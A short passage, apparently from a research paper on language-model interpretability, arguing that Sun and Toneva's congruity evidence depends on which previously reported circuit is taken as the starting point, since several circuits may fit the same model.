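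However, this evidence depends on the earlier circuits. Sun and Toneva produced variants of a language model by changing components outside the circuit that those studies had reported. If several circuits fit the model, a component outside one may belong to another, so the measured congruity could depend on which circuit the researcher starts from.
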